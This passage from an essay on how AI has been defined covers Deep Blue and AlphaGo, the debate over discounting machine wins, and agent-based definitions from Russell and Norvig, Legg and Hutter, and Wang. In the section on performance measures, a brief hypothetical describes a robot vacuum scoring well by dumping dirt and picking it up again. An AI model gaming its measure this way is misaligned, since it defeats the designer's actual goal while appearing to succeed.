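Companies also began to label their writing tools as AI. In February 2019 Google described the grammar correction in its word processor under the heading "Everyday AI: beyond spell check". Apple adopted the label later. When it announced a new autocorrect for the iPhone in June 2023, it used the terms "transformer language model" and "machine learning". A year later it announced Apple Intelligence, a set of features that included a proofreading tool, and it has marketed proofreading as AI since then.

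Dictation software is now also sold as AI. Microsoft acquired the Dragon products in 2022. In March 2025, after the Dragon name had been on boxed speech recognition software for almost thirty years, Microsoft announced Dragon Copilot, which it described as an AI assistant for doctors.

Some of this is marketing, as with many other products since chatbots became popular, but the products have also changed. Dragon NaturallySpeaking typed what a doctor dictated, whereas Dragon Copilot can listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Apple's proofreading tool suggests changes to word choice and sentence structure, which a program can't do just by looking words up in a list. Dictation is now called AI again after a long gap, while spell checking is mostly getting the name for the first time, about sixty years after Earnest needed a list of words to read handwriting.

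## Chess in 1997, and whether discounting a success is a mistake

Playing chess was once seen as a sign of intelligence, much more than spell checking was. Long before IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, people had published their views on what such a win would mean. We can compare some of these views with what the same people said later, and ask whether they were being unfair to the machine or had learned something about chess.

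### What people expected of a chess champion

Kasparov says in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* that people had for centuries taken chess as "a mark of unique intelligence", so the founders of computer science naturally treated it as a milestone. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, later pointed out that the early researchers who looked for the core of human thought in chess had overlooked the fact that some brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else, and some brilliant people play mediocre chess.

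In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter made the more specific prediction that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. A program might one day do so, he wrote, but it would be a program "of general intelligence", and it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Hofstadter had reasons for this prediction. Commenters on *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a 2023 online discussion, quote Melanie Mitchell's account of where it came from. Hofstadter had befriended Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player. Experiments had shown that expert players quickly recognise the kind of position they face and the kind of strategy it calls for, whereas programs searched through long sequences of moves. Hearst argued that programs would never match the best humans without this ability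 to recognise positions. The evidence seemed to support him, since the best programs of the mid-1970s played like good amateurs.

Predictions of when computers would beat top chess players were wrong in both directions. In 1957 Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early. In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied "No way" (Scientific American, 1990). Ten months later Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen.

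### How Deep Blue worked

Like Samuel's checkers program, Deep Blue used minimax search, but on a much larger scale, with 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess. It could examine up to 200 million positions a second, while *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts the human rate at about two.

Even a program that examines 200 million positions a second cannot look far ahead in chess if it considers every legal move. A player typically has about 35 legal moves. A *ply* is one move by one side, and a program that considers *b* moves at every turn and looks *d* plies ahead has to examine about *b*^*d* positions. Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes it had on average for a move. If it had considered all 35 moves at every turn, that would have covered less than seven plies.

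Deep Blue searched further by skipping moves that could not affect its decision, a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose it is playing White and has found that move A leaves it at least one pawn ahead. It then looks at move B and finds a reply that would leave it two pawns behind. It can ignore Black's other replies to B, because B is already worse than A. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), a pair of short essays on the match, Simon and Toshinori Munakata estimated that pruning and similar techniques brought *b* down to four or five. Deep Blue typically looked about twelve plies ahead, and much further along lines full of checks and captures.

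When the search stopped, Deep Blue scored the position with an *evaluation function*. Like Samuel's, this was a weighted sum of board features, but it had about 8,000 of them, and a feature's weight could depend on the kind of position. A bishop might count for more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. Deep Blue also had a store of prepared early moves, called an opening book, and tables of perfect play for endings with only a few pieces left.

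Kasparov lost the opening game of his first match against Deep Blue, in Philadelphia in February 1996, but won the match 4–2. He lost the 1997 rematch in New York 3½–2½, resigning the last game after 19 moves.

IBM had roughly doubled Deep Blue's speed between the matches. If searching *d* plies deep means examining *b*^*d* positions, doubling the speed adds only log 2 / log *b* plies, which is half a ply when *b* is 4 and slightly less when *b* is 5. Yet the grandmasters who watched both matches saw a marked change in how the machine played. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement came from added chess knowledge. Yasser Seirawan, the grandmaster who wrote the companion essay, attributed the win to "brute calculating ability". Kasparov thought he had lost more because of the machine's evaluation of positions than because of its speed, and the Deep Blue team agreed that its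 evaluation had improved most.

### "Only brute force"

Much of the public reaction was nevertheless similar to Seirawan's. Critics held that Deep Blue only did *brute-force search*, which means solving a problem by examining very many possibilities instead of by insight into it.

Kasparov had at first reacted differently. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described the opening game of 1996 as his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. Deep Blue had offered a pawn in a way he considered "extremely human" and beyond any computer. In fact, it had calculated far enough ahead to win the pawn back. Much like C in Turing's 1948 experiment, Kasparov saw the moves but not the rules that produced them.

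The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a *New York Times* story from just after that match, collected opinions from people who had thought about machine intelligence for years. Simon said he would describe what Deep Blue did as thinking, because it recognised and discarded useless possibilities. The philosopher John Searle called it "a hunk of junk". He considered chess mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. He thought a machine that beat people at it was no more important than a pocket calculator, and added that human intelligence requires consciousness.

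Hofstadter's comment is the one people still quote: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. A year later, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies. The comparison doesn't help either of them much, because everyone already agrees to call what airplanes do "flying".

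Others had reasons that did not depend on the details of the search. In *How Hard Is Chess*, published in *TIME* with one game of the 1997 match still to play, the computer scientist David Gelernter granted that no human being can play chess without thinking. But he argued that we take a calculator as evidence that arithmetic can be done without a mind, not that the calculator has one. In his view, Deep Blue wanted and feared nothing, so it had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. Lanier, in *Why the Deep Blues?*, worried that users may change their own behaviour to make a supposedly intelligent computer appear to work better.

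IBM hardly used the term "AI". According to Simon and Munakata, the company talked almost exclusively about its large parallel computer, which it also sold to businesses. So the reasons Deep Blue was not called AI at the height of its fame probably had little to do with anyone's opinion of its intelligence.

### Hofstadter after Deep Blue

Hofstadter continued to treat Deep Blue's victory as a discovery about chess. He later compared it with calculating the digits of pi, where machines had overtaken people decades earlier. He wrote that the machines' success with pi had shown calculation to be more mechanical than anyone had realised, and that Deep Blue had shown the same about chess. Neither result threatened his belief that human intelligence is profound.

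This looks like a clear case of moving the boundary, particularly as Hofstadter said in the 1996 article in The Spokesman-Review that music and literature were different because they require a soul, but he did not move it again when a machine composed music. He later told Mitchell that he would have staked his life on a prediction he had made about musical composition in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Then he came across EMI, a program that composed in the style of famous composers. At the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play an audience a little-known mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI, and many of the teachers there thought EMI's was the real Chopin.

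Hofstadter told Mitchell that he was terrified, when he could have said that mazurkas are more mechanical than we had realised. He admitted at a meeting at Google in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong" about chess, and by 2023 he had decided that the human mind was less mysterious than he had thought.

### The argument that discounting is bias

Those who accuse the critics of bias point first to timing. If chess had never required intelligence, someone could have said so while humans were still winning. Krašovec overstates this by arguing that the denial always comes after the machine has succeeded. Hofstadter had doubts as chess programs improved during the 1980s and 1990s, and he announced his change of mind after Deep Blue had won a single game, though he did change it because machines were winning.

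When Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, most commentators "expressed a sigh of relief that our brains are still superior", according to the newspaper column Science Musings (1996). Its writer suspected they were afraid of finding their own minds too much like Deep Blue. Anyone who was relieved by that win but found Kasparov's defeat a year later irrelevant was treating chess as evidence only when the machine lost.

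The computer scientist Ernest Davis came close to doing this in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. He thought that Kasparov had won in 1996 because he could step back from the game, work out where Deep Blue was weak and exploit it. Davis took this as proof that Hofstadter had been "profoundly right" about the power of abstraction. But he also wrote that if the next machine overcame this advantage, "the essential point remains". Davis was candid to say so beforehand, but Kasparov's win should not have counted as evidence for the theory if a loss could not have counted against it.

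The second complaint is that nobody holds people to the same standard. McDermott makes this case well, though he did not consider Deep Blue properly intelligent. Critics said that Deep Blue searched "blindly", without understanding the position. McDermott replies, much as Minsky had in 1961, that any real explanation of intelligence must account for it in terms of smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent.

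McDermott asks us to suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, so the right move "just occurs" to them and we call it insight. If a computer did the same, we could watch it check the positions one by one, and it would look like drudgery. McDermott thinks that if the unconscious version is intelligent, the explicit one must be too. That is hard to disagree with, but the argument covers only machines that use the same procedure as grandmasters, and he doubted that grandmasters search the way Deep Blue did.

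### Krašovec's explanation and the case of AlphaGo

Krašovec offers a psychological explanation for the denial, based on the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that awareness is a simplified model the brain makes of its own attention. We have no access to the processes that make us intelligent, only to this model, so we experience our intelligence as awareness and can hardly imagine one without the other. The denial then comes about as follows:

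1. People automatically treat things they interact with as aware. At a puppet show this is harmless, because they know that the puppets are not.
2. A machine that behaves intelligently makes the illusion harder to control. If intelligence goes with awareness, admitting that the machine is intelligent means believing that it is aware.
3. People are nevertheless sure that it is not aware.
4. They escape the contradiction by denying that the machine is intelligent.

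Krašovec wants to separate intelligence from awareness. His definition of intelligence doesn't require awareness, only autonomous decisions that are based on sensing the environment and are effective rather than random.

His main example is Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. A Go player has about 250 legal moves on each turn, far too many for Deep Blue's kind of search, and rules for scoring a position are very hard to write. As late as 2014, experts thought a computer champion was about ten years away, and many people believed that top-level Go needs something like creative intuition. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

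DeepMind had trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved it by having it play against itself. A second network estimated who was winning. AlphaGo still searched ahead but concentrated on moves that the first network rated promising.

Krašovec argues that after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, critics demoted Go from a game of intuition to mere mathematics. He cites Meredith Broussard, who wrote in 2018 that AlphaGo is not intelligent because it has no consciousness, and Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who stressed in 2019 that Go has fixed rules and a closed environment. He also cites Kate Crawford, who in 2021 called the program's surprising moves "statistical analysis at scale", and James Bridle, who in 2023 grouped Go with chess as a narrow domain of puzzles. In his best reply, to Crawford, Krašovec says that one could equally describe Lee's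 play as only billions of neurons firing, and nobody would conclude that Lee was not intelligent.

Krašovec's explanation fits Broussard very well, and also Searle and Gelernter. It fits the others less well. Gray and Suri objected to how limited the game is, which has no obvious connection with awareness, and McDermott thought Deep Blue unintelligent mainly because it was so narrow. Krašovec presents no experiment to test whether the contradiction he describes causes the denial.

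The before-and-after comparison is also incomplete, because the people who thought Go required intuition before 2016 were mostly computer scientists and journalists, and Krašovec does not show that any of the five critics had agreed with them. He also denies intelligence to programs that only apply preset rules. Deep Blue's engineers had written most of its rules by hand, so he should think that the people who dismissed it in 1997 were largely right.

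### The argument that discounting is a correction

The opposing view is that the critics had learned something about chess. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) argues that getting the right answers does not show that a machine has general intelligence, even though a machine with general intelligence would get them too. Chess seemed to need a broad mind until somebody represented the game as a branching tree of moves, which a computer could search. Roitblat says that when people are accused of moving the goalposts, they have often just recognized that a machine can solve a problem without general intelligence.

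This is correct as logic, but evidence can fall short of proof and still be very strong. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a win at chess might be worth. Suppose we know nothing about how a program works, and think there is a 5% chance that it has general intelligence (G) and a 95% chance that it is narrow (N). Suppose also that a program with general intelligence would beat the champion (W) 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule:

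P(G given W) = 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × P(W given N))

In 1979 Hofstadter thought that a narrow program had almost no chance of winning. If we put that chance at 1%, the probability that a winning program has general intelligence is 0.045 / 0.0545, or about 83%, so a win would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If we then discover that a narrow program with fast enough hardware wins 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.045 / 0.9, or 5%, the same as before the win.

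| Chance that a narrow program wins | Probability of general intelligence after a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% |

Someone who moves from the top row to the bottom one has changed their estimate of what narrow programs can do, but not their idea of what general intelligence is. The last column also shows that if they no longer count a win in the machine's favour, they can't count a loss against it, so Kasparov's victory in 1996 can no longer reassure them.

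The calculation depends on having a good reason to raise the 1% to 90%. If a critic raises it just because a machine has won, no machine can earn credit by winning. There was independent evidence about Deep Blue, because anyone could find out what the machine was and what it could not do. Davis pointed out that it could not answer questions such as "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Nobody needed Bayes' rule to work out whether Deep Blue had general intelligence, since its makers knew that it did not. The win changed what people could conclude about the next champion program if they knew nothing else about it.

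This also partly answers the charge of a double standard. Nobody can examine 200 million positions a second, so a person who wins at chess must be playing some other way, which may well draw on abilities that are useful elsewhere. Good chess can therefore be some evidence of intelligence in a person but almost none in a computer, as in McCarthy's example of repeating a string of digits.

### Whether the method matters

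The correction argument assumes that it matters how a machine produces its moves. The philosopher Ned Block defended that assumption in 1981, using a version of the look-up table that Shannon and McCarthy described in 1956. Block thought all the intelligence in such a machine's conversation would belong to the programmers who wrote the table. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it.

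The practical reply is that no machine would have time to work through every possibility, as Newman and Turing had said of chess in their 1952 broadcast. There are roughly 10⁴⁴ possible chess positions, and Deep Blue, at 200 million a second, would have needed more than 10²⁸ years to visit them all. Someone judging a real champion can therefore conclude that it isn't simply looking everything up, though this doesn't answer Block's point about what intelligence *is*.

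The reply does not rule out a machine like Deep Blue, which had neither a complete table nor general intelligence. Deep Blue even used small tables where it could. Early in the last game of the 1997 match, it gave up a knight for a powerful attack, a move that came from its opening book. Human grandmasters memorise openings too, so using an opening book is a poor reason to treat Deep Blue differently from its human opponent.

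Whatever one thinks about minds, there is a practical reason to care how a machine solved a problem. Knowing its method helps us predict what else it can solve, which is much of what people want to know when they ask if it is intelligent. Roitblat illustrates this with a puzzle. A checkerboard has two diagonally opposite corners cut off, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, cover the board? A computer could try every arrangement. Or one could notice that each domino covers one black and one red square, while the missing corners were the same colour, so the board no longer has equal numbers of black and red squares and the dominoes can't cover it. Both methods solve this puzzle, but only the second gives an immediate answer for a board a hundred times larger.

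People apply the same idea to animals. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, note that pigeons can find their way home from more than 100 kilometres away, but that we don't call an individual pigeon intelligent for this because we attribute it to an instinct the whole species shares. We don't call a person intelligent for learning to walk, either. So computers are not the only case in which people discount an impressive performance because of how it comes about.

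### Fair and unfair revisions

A critic is easier to believe if they stated the criterion before the machine met it. Searle had argued since 1980 that running a program is not enough for a mind, so he had no reason to revise his view after Deep Blue's win, and Gelernter published his reasons before the match was over. Neither changed his criterion to exclude Deep Blue. But no game of chess could have changed their minds, so the 1997 result was not evidence for their view either.

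Hofstadter fails this test because he had predicted the opposite. Holding that against him would be unreasonable, since a rule against changing criteria after seeing the result would stop people learning from experiments. He said openly that he had changed his mind, and gave a reason that others could check by looking at how the machine worked. He also treated music as a serious test and was shaken when a program did well at it.

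It also helps to ask whether the critic would apply the same reason to a person. McDermott's complaint about narrowness passes this test, because we would hesitate to call someone intelligent in general if they played brilliant chess but could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game they had just won. The objection that "it only follows mechanical steps" fails, because the steps in a brain would look just as mechanical if we could see them.

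The critics were right that winning at chess does not require general intelligence. Those who said that Deep Blue showed no intelligence at all, because search is mechanical, had a much weaker case. McDermott seems about right in calling it "a little bit" intelligent, with a tremendous amount of knowledge about an incredibly narrow area.

Go differs from chess because, after Deep Blue, few people can have believed that a program would need to be able to discuss poetry to become champion. A narrow program had already won at one board game, and Searle had pointed out twenty years before AlphaGo that both chess players can see everything, which is equally true of Go. So it was fair to say in 2016 that AlphaGo's win was poor evidence of general intelligence, and Gray and Suri had good reason to write that life is more complicated than a game of Go.

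But the claim about Go was that it needs intuition, a sense players cannot put into rules of which moves are worth considering. AlphaGo's first network provided something very similar. DeepMind reported that in an earlier match, against the European champion Fan Hui, the program evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Someone who had said that Go needs intuition could reasonably conclude that a machine can have a form of it, or explain what human intuition has that the network lacks, but calling the result "just statistics" does neither. The complaint about narrowness also became somewhat weaker at the end of 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single learning method to master chess, shogi and Go from their rules alone, although it had to train a separate network for each game.

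## Definitions by sensing, deciding and acting, 1995 to 2026

Arguments about chess and Go depended largely on what those games require of people, and opinions about that changed. A definition that doesn't refer to people should be less likely to shift. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known textbook in the field, Russell and Norvig (1995) based their account of AI on the rational agent, which "does the right thing". Several later definitions take a similar approach.

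### Thinking or acting, humanly or rationally

Russell and Norvig's grid of definitions has four cells.

| | Humanly | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Reach answers by the processes a human mind uses | Draw only valid conclusions |
| Acting | Behave as a person would | Do whatever can be expected to achieve the goal best |

The imitation game belongs under acting humanly, as does the Dartmouth wording about behaviour people would call intelligent in a human. Thinking humanly requires a model of the brain, which the university course page *rational agents* treats as a matter for cognitive science. Thinking rationally is an ideal that goes back to Aristotle. *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on the same scheme, raises two problems with it. First, not all intelligent behaviour comes from logical deliberation. Someone who touches a hot stove, for example, should pull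 their hand away before reasoning about it. Second, logic doesn't determine which of the countless valid conclusions are worth drawing.

Russell and Norvig chose acting rationally. An agent in their sense receives percepts through sensors and acts through actuators, such as motors or a screen. Its percept sequence is everything it has perceived so far, and its behaviour is a function from percept sequences to actions:

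*f*: P* → A

Here P* is the set of all possible percept sequences and A is the set of available actions. One could in principle write out *f* as a table with a row for every percept sequence, though the table would be infinite unless the sequences had a maximum length. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* distinguishes this function from the program that computes it. Two machines can therefore have the same function even if one looks up its actions and the other calculates them.

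Judging an agent also requires a performance measure, which scores the state of the agent's surroundings over time. The designer chooses this measure and can easily choose badly. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for the dirt it picks up could score very well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again, so it would be better to award points for a clean floor.

A rational agent picks the action it can expect to score best, given what it has perceived and whatever knowledge its makers built in. An action can be rational even if it turns out badly. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses a quiet street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner. Crossing was still rational, because he had no reason to expect the door.

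Other definitions include more requirements. David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel wrote in 1998 that an intelligent agent does what suits its circumstances and its goal, stays flexible when either changes, learns from experience, and chooses appropriately despite limited perception and "finite computation". In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Nils Nilsson defined intelligence as the quality that enables something to function "appropriately and with foresight" in its environment.

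### A thermostat and a route planner

The agent definition is easiest to understand by applying it to a simple device and then to a more complicated one.

| | Thermostat | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A thermometer | A satellite receiver, live traffic reports and a screen for entering the destination |
| Decision rule | Heating on below 19°C, off above 21°C, otherwise no change | Search the map for the route with the shortest expected time |
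| Actions | Switch the heating on or off | Display and speak directions |
| Goal | Keep the room near 20°C | Get the driver there quickly |

If performance is measured by how many minutes the room stays between 19°C and 21°C, the thermostat does nearly as well as any agent could with that sensor and those two actions. It might do slightly better by switching off early, because radiators stay warm for a while. It will heat an empty house, but that isn't irrational in Russell and Norvig's sense, because it cannot detect that everyone has gone out.

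Suppose a route planner must choose between a motorway and a back road. The motorway takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 70 minutes on the fifth, when there is a jam, so its expected time is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38 minutes. The back road always takes 35. Without live traffic reports, the planner should recommend the back road, although the motorway is quicker on most days. If a report shows that the motorway is clear, the planner should recommend the motorway, because its percept sequence now includes that report.

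The answer also depends on the goal. A driver whose train leaves in 32 minutes cares about the chance of catching it, which is 80% by motorway and zero by the back road. Although only the goal has changed, the planner should now recommend the motorway even without a traffic report.

Both devices meet the definition, and many people think a definition of AI that includes a thermostat is too broad. According to the blog post *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), John McCarthy went further than this definition in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), crediting a thermostat with three beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK.

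The usual reply is that intelligence comes in degrees. McCarthy later defined it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. On this view, there is no harm in saying that a thermostat has very little intelligence. That is reasonable, but an agent's degree of rationality cannot be used to measure its intelligence. A thermostat is close to perfectly rational because it can do so little, whereas a skilled taxi driver in a strange city may choose a route much worse than the best possible one. A useful scale would have to account for how hard or varied an agent's tasks are.

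Whether a thermostat has a goal is also open to doubt. *The Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2016) borrows an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and proposes that a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one is useful for understanding its behaviour. *John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2020) also makes this depend on the observer. Someone who lives with a thermostat can usefully think of it as trying to keep the room warm, while an engineer repairing it may do better to think of it as a switch. Turing made a similar point in 1948 about two people who disagree because one of them has found out the rules. The definition doesn't compare the machine with people, but on Sutton's account a person still has to decide whether the machine has a goal.

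### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to provide a scale that would work for any machine or animal. They started from definitions of human intelligence that experts had given and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

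Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which chooses its next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which determines what the agent observes and how much reward it receives after each action. The rewards take the place of a goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
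- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, called the reference machine.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the answer marked correct is 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Agents that try simple explanations first will do best in simple environments, so this weighting raises their scores.

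One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game on a playground slide. In round *k*, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of 2^−(*k*+4), or climb, for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round and receives 2^−*k*, where *k* is now the number of that round. An agent that always rests receives 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16 in total. An agent that always climbs receives nothing in the odd rounds and 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3 in the even ones, so looking one round ahead leads to a higher total reward.

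As a simplified example of the measure, suppose the slide and chess are the only two environments, the slide has a complexity of 3 bits and chess 10 bits, and a chess computer can expect a reward of 0.9 at chess. These numbers are invented, and real programs for both games would be much longer. The weights are 2^−3 = 1/8 for the slide and 2^−10 = 1/1024 for chess.

| Agent | Reward on the slide | Reward at chess | Score |
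|---|---|---|---|
| Always rests | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0078 |
| Always climbs | 0.333 | 0 | 0.0417 |
| Chess computer | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |

The climber's score, for example, is 1/8 × 0.333 + 1/1024 × 0 = 0.0417. The chess computer comes last although it is excellent at the harder game. Legg and Hutter likewise think Deep Blue would score very low. They rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well and usually repeats the best one, because that program would learn something in a great many environments. Because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses, they are unsure whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

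Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment and there are infinitely many environments to add up. Legg and Hutter concede this, but argue that a definition need not be a practical test. They point out that mathematicians have a good definition of a random sequence even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness built a prototype test and tried it on several artificial agents. Such a test can use only a limited sample of environments, so its results are estimates.

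The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. If the machine had the rules of chess built in, a program describing chess could be very short. Swapping the two complexities in the toy example gives the chess computer a score of 0.1125 and the climber 0.0003. Changing the reference machine alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but here a change of seven bits reverses the ranking. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but acknowledged that they had no elegant way to settle it. In 2015, however, Hutter and Jan Leike called the measure "entirely subjective".

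Some critics also reject the use of Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects using simplicity to set the weights. The formula would then need other weights, because an infinite number of environments can't all be weighted equally.

Finally, the measure ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter thought that adding limits on resources to a definition of intelligence was "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it the more intelligent of the two just because its brain was smaller. That is fair, but the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real machine could run because it considers every environment and every possible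 future before each move.

### Wang's definition

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks that anything needs intelligence only because its resources are limited. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its surroundings when it lacks the knowledge and resources to deal with its tasks perfectly, a definition Wang first proposed in 1995. A system is in this position if its capacity is finite, new tasks can arrive at any moment and have to be done in time, and those tasks can be about anything.

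Wang objects that tests of intelligence nearly always have a time limit, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility. Many critics of Deep Blue felt the same way about its brute-force search.

This definition excludes the thermostat, which will respond to 18°C next year exactly as it does today. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, also by Wang, contrasts intelligent systems with "instinctive" ones, whose solution to a given problem stays the same over time. The definition also excludes a route planner with a complete map and enough time to search it, however good its directions are. Current chatbots are harder to classify because they can use what somebody told them earlier in a conversation, but the underlying network usually stays the same as they do.

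The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a series of commentaries on Wang's article. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts Wang's definition as one among many but objects to using it to decide what counts as AI. Wang says a good definition should be exact, and Stone replies that Wang's makes sense only after two and a half pages of explanation. Stone prefers a "big tent" and quotes a 2016 definition of AI as technologies inspired by the ways people sense, learn, reason and act. That definition is inclusive, but it again defines AI by reference to people.

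Another reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving more weight to success at tasks, as we do when we call an animal or a human expert intelligent. Wang judges a system by whether it adjusts to its experience, and the adjustment may make things worse if the future differs from that experience. By this standard, a system could be intelligent and fail at nearly everything. Wang accepts this because no system can guarantee success in an unpredictable world, but someone choosing between two products would want to know which one works.

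Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, complains that Wang has defined only intelligence and left out the "artificial". Rapaport would define AI as the study of how much of cognition, including perception, language and emotion, a computer can carry out. Under that definition, a solved problem is an answer to the field's main question, so it remains part of the field.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, calls existing definitions too centred on humans and proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. This resembles Nilsson's "foresight". Chen's definition would exclude a thermostat that only reacts to the present temperature. It might include a route planner that forecasts traffic jams, depending on whether the benefit, which goes mostly to the driver, counts as the planner's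 own.

### Whether the boundary stays put

Under Elaine Rich's 1983 definition, a task stops being AI when machines become better at it than people. This can't happen under the definitions based on agents. A route planner that starts to outperform every taxi driver still has the same sensors, actions and goal, so it still counts as AI. Legg and Hutter point out that an agent's score doesn't depend on how well other agents do.

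They also write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic look-up table, so someone who accepts their measure can't call a high-scoring machine unintelligent because its methods turn out to be mechanical. Deep Blue scores low because it can only play chess, not because of how it plays. A person who could do nothing except play chess would also score low.

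Wang's definition is more vulnerable to the AI effect. Rapaport quotes Daniel Schlegel's remark that the effect would be "lurking" in the definition without the word "capacity". Once a system understood a task so well that it no longer had to adapt, its performance would then stop being intelligent. Because the definition includes "capacity", a system that can adapt remains intelligent while it does something routine. But if engineers work out a complete procedure for the task and build a machine that only follows it, Wang would say that the machine has no intelligence. That judgement depends on how the machine works, and would have been the same before anyone built it.

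People can still move the boundary by changing what they ask of machines. Designers choose performance measures, and builders of practical tests have to choose environments. If test builders drop environments that machines have mastered, the standard rises each time machines improve. They may have a good reason to do this, since a test that every machine passes can't rank the machines. Nilsson left people out of his 2009 definition, but in 2005 he had proposed measuring progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Legg and Hutter's formula is fixed, though nobody can calculate it, and they expected the everyday concept of intelligence to keep changing with technology. They noted that people once regarded feats of memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of human intelligence.

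These definitions have little influence on what people call AI. Hardly anyone uses the name for a thermostat, and the researchers surveyed by Krafft and colleagues were divided over whether a robot vacuum cleaner counts as AI. Wang separates a "dictionary definition", which records how people use a word, from a "working definition", which sets a goal for research. He also observes that many researchers add or drop the label "AI" depending on its public image. A technology can therefore lose the name while meeting every working definition. A written definition influences usage more when somebody can enforce it, as governments can with legal definitions such as the European Union's. That definition, like the OECD's, borrows from the idea of an agent.

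## Definitions by technique, and the choice made in law, 2018 to 2026

Legislators who want to regulate AI have to define it, and companies then read the definition closely to find out whether they must comply. Between 2018 and 2026, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union tried all three kinds of definition, and one American statute contains all three.

### What policy documents said in 2019

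Krafft and colleagues sorted definitions of AI into the four cells of Russell and Norvig's grid, writing "ideal" where the textbook has "rational". They found that policy documents compare AI with people more often than researchers do.

They surveyed researchers twice, in May and July 2019. In the first survey, only 18 of the 98 respondents wrote a definition. Two members of the team classified these definitions separately and agreed on 56% of them. After discussing the rest, they put 72% on the ideal side of the grid. The finding that about two-thirds of researchers preferred ideal definitions comes from the second survey, in which 86 people chose the best of four sample definitions, one from each cell.

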